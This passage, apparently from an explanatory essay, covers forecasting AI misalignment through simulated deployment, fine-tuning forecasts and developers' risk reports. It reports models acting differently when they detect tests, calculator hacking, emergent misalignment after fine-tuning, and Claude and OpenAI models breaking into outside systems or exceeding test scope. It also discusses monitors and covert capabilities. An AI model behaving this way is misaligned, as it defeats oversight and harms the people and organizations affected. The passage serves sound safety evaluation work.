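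The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. With a perfect simulation of the setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers have more control over a simulation than over changes in users' habits. However, the explanation came after the errors were known, so new forecasts are needed to confirm it.

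For the typical category of misbehavior, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions may account for part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a window of several weeks, but they suggest replaying only the most recent ones.

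In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published simulated rates for GPT-5.5 but described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms in that category. That category also decided the comparison with no change, so that result may partly reflect the grading rather than the models.

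### Models that notice a test

Forecasts may also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, because artificial tests are easy to recognize. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from tests or from real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

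*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also measured "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of traditional alignment tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. A reply in the paper's forum discussion says that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious in real use as well as in simulations.

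Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files and use live services. An unreleased model can't safely act on real files and services, so the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judge model compared a real session with a simulated one, it at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

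Awareness of being tested became more common again with a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as real 42.6% of the time, and OpenAI considers this rate more informative than the rate of test awareness.

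The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior by Astra and 73 for Sol. If Astra never misbehaved when it detected the test, and detected it equally often in all kinds of task, its true rate would be about 10% higher than the simulated one, which is a small error compared with the others. Astra also had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. The error could be much larger if Astra detects tests mainly in tasks where it would otherwise be likely to misbehave, or if it detects tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

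Models' suspicion that they are being tested is a bigger problem in artificial tests. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

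### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

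*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. The correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for private data. Errors in the six categories most connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the data contain little of the work agents now do.

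Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, because the reasoning shows that the model was unsure. Sheahan and Carroll still think public data is useful for ordinary conversations. An outsider could use it to learn roughly which failures are common, but a factor of 11 is too wide to check a developer's claim that a rate has halved.

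### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can miss rare behaviors, and OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure those that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

The registered prediction about new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. A behavior that occurs in 0.00286% of replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which fits the prediction.

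The assumption about the audit has had little testing. The only known new misalignment in these releases was calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. The team ran the audit on a simulated deployment of that model and found that it would have caught the behavior before release. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1, so catching it is weak evidence that the audit would notice a behavior that appeared ten times in 700,000 replies.

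Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This could measure rarer failures without relying on Anthropic's method of extrapolating to unseen ones. Neither approach would predict a failure that depends on something new, such as a tool the previous model didn't have, because no old conversation would prompt it.

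## Predicting misalignment from training data

OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.4's release because it had already trained the model. A forecast based only on the training data could be made earlier, while the developer can still change the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose.

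### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects far from those in its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. On questions unrelated to coding, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, which they called emergent misalignment.

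The request that precedes flawed code in the training data matters as much as the flaws. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, says that the misalignment mostly went away when the code stayed the same but users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible outcomes. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's report that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey as pre-registered and concludes that the experts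 failed to predict the result.

Mixing real and invented results was a sensible precaution against hindsight bias, since many people claimed after publication that they had expected the finding. But respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from their answers. The survey is evidence that researchers' intuitions were poor on one striking result, but it doesn't measure their calibration.

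### What counts as a failure

For each question in AlignmentForecastBench, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a specific model on a specific dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy).

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the failure but would get past a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain accurate answers on subjects like law and geography. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of training examples, and most of these datasets have examples of a failure mixed in.

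Chen and colleagues measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, one of which was misaligned. The model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The outcome was "Yes" if the average rate of misaligned answers rose and the rise passed two tests.

The first is a statistical test that compares the two rates question by question and requires p < 0.05. With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can pass. The second test therefore requires the rise to exceed

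floor = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. K is a multiplier chosen for each model so that at most 5% of harmless runs would pass. If harmless training typically raised sycophancy by 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, and K were 3, the rise would have to exceed 1.3 points.

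The labels are fairly stable, since drawing new answers from the same models would change only about 2.2% of them. That figure doesn't account for differences between training runs. Evans notes that training the same model twice on the same data can produce different amounts of misalignment, so some outcomes may be less predictable than the 2.2% suggests.

### Stronger models and new data

The forecaster learned from 12 weaker models, and the test used the five strongest. This imitates a developer's position, because the next model is usually stronger than those the developer has already studied. Testing on stronger models matters particularly for emergent misalignment, because the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the effect was consistently stronger in larger models, and that training on insecure code had almost no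 such effect on GPT-4o-mini.

The test also used datasets that the forecaster had not learned from. Otherwise, if the forecaster had learned that sycophantic business advice corrupted a weaker model, it could have predicted the same for a stronger one without evaluating the data.

Of the 426 test questions, 95 (22%) resolved "Yes". The questions came from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine test datasets were versions of a single collection of conversations, UltraChat. As with forecasts about a single year of AI progress, there are far fewer independent observations than questions.

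### The four signals

The "decomposed forecaster" that Chen and colleagues built combines four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the new model:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| α, the failure's base rate | How often this failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs |
| γ, coherence | How deliberately and consistently the data push a model toward this failure |
| B, breadth | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure |
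| b, the model's starting rate | How often the model chooses the misaligned answer before fine-tuning |

Two AI models produce the coherence scores. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any bad behavior in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, along with some of the examples, and scores the data from 0 to 100 for each failure. The forecaster uses the average of five scores.

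B is included because a dataset that causes one failure often causes others. B's correlation with the number of failures that actually increased was 0.79.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the signals:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training questions. If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the data are one standard deviation worse than average on both coherence and breadth, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast rises to 71%.

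Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the negative weight on γ may only offset too large a weight on B. It doesn't mean that data aimed at a particular failure are safer. Removing γ left the forecasts about as accurate.

### Good ranking, bad probabilities

The main measure of discrimination here is AUROC, another name for the AUC. Pairing each of the 95 "Yes" cases with each of the 331 "No" cases gives 31,445 pairs. The decomposed forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 means that it gave the "Yes" case the higher probability in about 25,200 of them, counting each tie as half.

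Frontier models did much worse when Chen and colleagues simply showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The 17 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448.

The Brier score needs a different reference point. If 22.3% of cases are "Yes", always saying 22.3% scores 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173. A forecaster who didn't know the test set's rate could have used the 24.6% from the training questions and scored 0.174. The table measures skill against the 0.173:

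| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.50 | 0.173 | 0% |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Inkling, an open model, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Inkling without fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |

When given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate. If Sol's discrimination in Murphy's decomposition was about as good as the regression's, its probabilities must typically have been about 27 percentage points away from the observed frequencies.

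A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 21 of 100 fine-tuning runs increase a failure. Two forecasters both pick out the same 40 riskier runs, 18 of which turn out badly, while only 3 of the other 60 do:

| Forecaster | Riskier runs | Other runs | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 45% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.128 |
| Alarmist | 80% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.190 |
| Always the base rate | 21% | 21% | 0.50 | 0.166 |

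The alarmist would be as useful as the calibrated forecaster to a developer choosing which 40 datasets to inspect. But a developer who rejects any dataset with a forecast risk above 15% would reject all 100 using the alarmist's forecasts, and only 40 using the calibrated forecaster's. The logistic regression largely avoids overstating risk in this way because it learns its weights from past outcomes.

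The regression's expected calibration error was 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models asked directly. This measure groups forecasts by probability and averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, without squaring them as Murphy's does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the frontier models because Chen and colleagues described the second test to them in words but didn't give them its numerical floor, while the regression learned from outcomes that already reflected that floor.

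The published standard error of about 0.03 also understates the uncertainty in the AUROC of 0.801, because it treats all 426 questions as independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

The test needed stronger models because some methods more flexible than logistic regression outperformed it only on the weaker ones. On new data but familiar weaker models, they reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the regression. On the stronger models, they scored between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the regression.

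### What reading the data adds

Some failures are more common than others, so a failure's base rate alone predicts fairly well. It gives an AUROC of 0.713, better than any frontier model asked directly, and a Brier score of 0.153. Adding the model's starting rate improves these to 0.736 and 0.148. The full forecaster's skill is only about 9% relative to that baseline, which doesn't use the training data.

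A developer choosing between datasets needs to know which is more likely to cause a given failure, such as deception. The base rate for a failure is the same for every dataset, so it can't rank them, and its AUROC within a single failure is exactly 0.5. Adding the model's starting rate of that failure raises the AUROC to 0.70, and reading the data raises it to about 0.80.

Reading the training data hardly helps the forecaster predict which failures a given dataset will cause. Its AUROC within a dataset is 0.84 whether or not it reads the data. The forecaster is also weak at telling models apart, because only the starting rate differs between two models trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues therefore describe it as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is.

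*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on false answers became more misaligned the more strongly they still believed the answers were false. The strength of that belief might be a better signal about the model, but it was measured after training, so a forecaster would have to find a way to estimate it beforehand.

Another option is to train weaker models on the data first. When Chen and colleagues showed frontier models how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model. Even with the weaker models' results, the frontier models ranked cases less accurately than the regression did without them.

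### From multiple choice to behavior

A model that picks a sycophantic answer from a list won't necessarily flatter users in conversation. OpenAI's forecasts, by contrast, concerned misbehavior in real use. In one experiment relevant to this difference, Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations before fine-tuning.

On the multiple-choice questions, all four tested models ended up less misaligned with the forecaster's filtering than with no filtering, but three of the four improvements were tiny. Removing the same number of conversations at random worked better for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers by 1.3 percentage points with no filtering, 1.2 with the forecaster's filtering and 0.7 with random removal.

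They also had another AI model hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and score how concerning its behavior was. Filtering the data with the forecaster made no clear difference to the scores. This was a hard test because UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, but the result provides no evidence that the forecasts carry over to open conversation.

A single label may not be enough to determine whether training made a model misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that overall misalignment rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behavior. AlignmentForecastBench avoids the second problem by scoring 16 failures separately, but its results still depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions.

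Whether a dataset causes misalignment also depends on the training procedure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master their training task before they become misaligned, so the same data could be safe in a short training run and harmful in a long one. Chen and colleagues trained models for three passes through every dataset. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and only datasets of 1,000 examples. How well the forecasts would work for larger datasets or reinforcement learning is unknown.

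An auditor that looks for bad examples may also miss some risks. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models applied the same behavior where it was inappropriate. Misaligned responses on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to the length of the responses. An auditor that reports on the meaning of the examples could easily miss such a cause.

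### Forecasts of other AI experiments

Experts also struggle to predict more ordinary research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and a language model could tell from descriptions which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers from a pool of 25 in natural language processing judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 48.9%, about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers was right on 64.4%.

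The difference is seven pairs, and each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the trained system's lead over the experts is suggestive but not conclusive. Picking the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts using the same questions, which inflates that figure. The evidence that the system can predict results at all is much stronger, because it was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs.

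Frontier models without this training were right about half the time. That score may understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues asked the experts once but asked each model twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%.

In both studies, training on past outcomes helped much more than training on a model's own written reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 48% after training on its reasoning. Inkling's AUROC was 0.542 after training on its reasoning, compared with 0.682 after training on outcomes alone. But Inkling's result is hard to interpret because keeping only its successful reasoning had removed most of the "Yes" cases.

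Models asked directly for forecasts also do poorly outside AI research. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. None was right more than 52.6% of the time, while always answering "No" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also substantially overconfident. GPT-5.4 did far better at choosing which of several technical approaches would lead to an advance, getting 79% right.

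A numerical prediction can be partly right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. It divides each error by the average change between earlier scores in the series and caps the result at 2. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

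The researchers also estimated that even a forecaster who knew the true average result would have an average error of at least 0.211, because scores vary by chance. They measured this variation by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each. The best models had closed about half the gap between the no-change baseline and the 0.211 minimum, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. Measured from the harder baseline, which is the best score so far, they had closed about 43% of the gap.

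The floor is probably too low, because it leaves out differences in how a programmer might implement the same description. If so, the models are closer to the limit than these percentages indicate. Estimating an equivalent floor for AlignmentForecastBench would require fine-tuning the same models on the same data several times, and would show how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove.

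## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In a 186-page report from August 2026 on the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low" without giving a probability. OpenAI could count how often GPT-5.4 made up facts once people were using it, but when a forecast says a catastrophe is unlikely, graders have nothing to count unless the catastrophe happens.

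### What "low" covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment rating covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The rating excludes harm from sloppy code and honest mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that most of the harm in OpenAI's recent security failures was incidental, so an assessment of deliberate harm alone misses too much.

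Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and interference in government decisions. For each kind of misalignment, it divides the risk into factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The argument consists of eight claims, all stated in words rather than numbers. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances.

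| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
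| The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Most of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities, which would let a model work against its developer without leaving signs in its reasoning or actions. The lack of such signs in tests and monitored use is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong, provided models don't have these capabilities. If they do, that evidence is much weaker, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would also fail.

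This shared premise limits how low an estimate of the risk can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities and, if they do, a 20% chance that they are severely misaligned. That person must put the chance of severe misalignment at 2% or more, however reassuring the other evidence is.

Anthropic judged that its claims implied a "very low" risk but reported "low" because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company's February 2026 rating was also "very low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

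### METR's review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

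A reader can accept the report's conclusion and still learn little from it. Suppose Anthropic would publish a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low before reading the rating should be about 86% sure afterward. If Anthropic's method would instead detect a high risk 90% of the time, that person should be about 97% sure.

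Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models improve, so their verdict on July's models doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

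METR's assessment of AI that automates research was also mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had found in its May review that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

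### Why outcomes alone can't test the claim

Suppose "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, but the true risk is 1%. The expected difference in log score between a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1% is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.014 nats a year

Evidence favoring one forecast over the other by about 20 to 1 (three nats) would take, on average, a little over 200 years to accumulate.

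Years without a catastrophe would also mislead the grader. Each one favors the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast by 0.009 nats, and only a catastrophe favors the 1% forecast, by 2.3 nats. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance of a century with no catastrophe, which would put the incorrect 0.1% forecast ahead by odds of about 2.5 to 1. If the true risk is 0.1%, establishing this against a rival forecast of 1% would take even longer, about 445 years on average.

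The models will be replaced within months. A grader could combine the records of ten companies over 20 years to get 200 company-years, but the companies use similar methods, and a single flaw or attack could affect several of them at once. Models at the end of that period would also have little in common with Mythos 5.

### The rule of three

Tests can provide many more trials than years can. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

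(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester would notice every failure. If the tester notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, running more trials won't correct the limit.

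Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much these assumptions matter. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases, and the fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

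If all 481 million transcripts count as trials, the rule of three puts the rate of anything worse than these four cases below about 6 in a billion. But a model can't break into an outside system without a connection to one. Counting only the original 141,000 transcripts, in which a connection seemed possible, raises the limit to about 21 in a million, roughly 3,400 times as high. Neither figure is reliable, because all four cases came from tests by the same outside partner and the transcripts were not independent.

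The large search found all four known cases again. Even if nobody had known about them in advance, a search that catches only 47% of such cases would find all four 5% of the time. A better check would be to plant many realistic cases in the records and count how many the search finds.

### Incident rates and near misses

Less serious incidents happen often enough that forecasts of them can be scored. In a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on, as was then standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

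If one person had forecast a 1% chance of such behavior in each run and another had forecast 21%, close to the observed rate, the results would favor the second forecast by about 20 nats. A record of catastrophes would take two centuries to provide three nats. Treating the runs as independent exaggerates the evidence, since all 43 used the same task, but the 1% forecast would look poor even if they counted as only ten independent runs.

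This rate can be used to test whether a developer knows how its model behaves when a task gives the model an opportunity to exceed its instructions, but it isn't enough to calculate the risk of catastrophe. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4. Anthropic published its risk report ten days later and had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

Near misses, in which a failure gets past some safeguards before another stops it, provide evidence about the later steps toward a catastrophe. Suppose models attempt something dangerous 20 times a year and each of three safeguards misses 10% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, an attempt will get past all three about once every 50 years. An observer can check this estimate much sooner, because about two attempts a year should get past the first safeguard.

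The calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause disables all three in 1% of attempts, the expected number of complete failures rises from 0.02 a year to about 0.22. OpenAI had a failure of roughly this kind in 2026, when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A single forecasting error therefore left OpenAI without a safeguard on a model that was more dangerous than it expected.

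### Predicting test results before running the tests

A developer can also show that it understands a model by predicting results it hasn't seen. Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" for this purpose in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model and submits its own test results. The regulator prepares a wider set of tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer, who can't run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results.

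If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, its safety claims become less credible. Chan suggests that the regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve, but he doesn't say which response would be appropriate. The additional tests might use different tools or cover different dangerous tasks, to find out whether the developer's knowledge extends beyond the cases it has already examined.

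Yes-or-no predictions have the same weakness as Finley's tornado forecasts, because a developer whose model succeeds on 36 of 40 tests could be right 90% of the time by always answering "yes". If the developer gave probabilities instead, the regulator could compare its Brier score with 0.09, the score from forecasting 90% for every test. Chan suggests the more demanding standard of beating a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

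A regulator could instead run more tests and skip the predictions. Chan acknowledges that a wide range of good results might justify confidence in a model even if some were surprising. Predictions are more useful when no set of tests can cover everything the model will encounter after release, because they show how far someone's judgment can be trusted on untested cases. They would be less useful if everyone were equally bad at predicting, which Chan considers possible.

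### Forecasts by outside reviewers

METR's review gave a best guess without a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. A reviewer could add probabilities for questions that will resolve within a year, such as whether a later search will find another serious incident in the same records, or whether the monitoring will catch at least 90% of planted cases in an independent test. Readers could then compare the reviewer's forecasting record with the developer's.

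Forecasters could also be scored on changes in Anthropic's rating. If two reviewers in February had given 20% and 60% chances that the next report would rate the misalignment risk higher than "very low", their Brier scores would now be 0.64 and 0.16. But the developer decides how this question resolves, as with the AI Digest questions about OpenAI's risk levels, so a measured result is a better thing to forecast.

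Reviewers also need access to the evidence, and readers need to know what it was. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to withhold confidential information that could help other developers advance. A record of scored forecasts would help in such cases, because readers can check a forecast's outcome even when they can't see the evidence behind it.

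A reviewer who depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid alarming forecasts, and a developer may prefer reviewers who have been reassuring before. Having someone other than the developer choose the reviewer would reduce both problems. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

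### Which of OpenAI's statements could resolve

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate.

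By November, the company was using safety cases and requiring reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. The overall conclusion of a safety case is as hard to score as Anthropic's "low", but some of the statements supporting it are more precise:

| Statement | Could it resolve? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Yes, in a drill |
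| Advanced training runs have no internet connection | Yes, if someone looks for exceptions |
| Monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity | Only after someone defines "concerning" and sets a success rate |
| The Astra model may have reached the Critical level of cyber capability | No, because "may" fits either answer |
| Very significant increases in GPT-5.4's misbehavior are unlikely | No, without a size for the increase and a probability |

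The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the 35-second limit in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If OpenAI met the limit in all of 60 independent drills, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 5%. That would be useful, but the limit covers only the time after someone gives the order to stop. Nobody was monitoring the model in the Hugging Face breach, so a fast stop would have helped only once someone noticed the problem another way.

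The 30-minute target that Constantin reports addresses this earlier stage but is much less precise. OpenAI could turn it into a forecast by publishing a description of the activities it covers and a probability for a specific prediction, such as "at least 95% of planted cases will cause an alert within 30 minutes".

Even a factual premise can be wrong for a long time before anyone reports it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A statement that the filters covered all traffic would have resolved as false as soon as someone checked.

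### Putting numbers on "low"

One objection to scoring Anthropic's claim is that "low" has no numerical meaning. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to leave 20% of the harm, while another reads them as 10% and 40%. Their combined estimates would then differ by a factor of 20. Both readers could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether to release the model.

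Defenders of verbal ratings can object that a number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but that is a good reason to publish a range with the number, not to omit the number. The range shows readers how much the forecaster might change the estimate after new evidence, and the single probability can be scored.

When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers learned that its view had worsened, but not by how much. Such changes would be easier to judge if Anthropic listed in advance the observations that would raise or lower the rating. The table of contents of its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview lists a section on observations that could change the assessment. Attaching a probability to each observation would turn the list into a set of forecasts.

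### Developers who grade themselves

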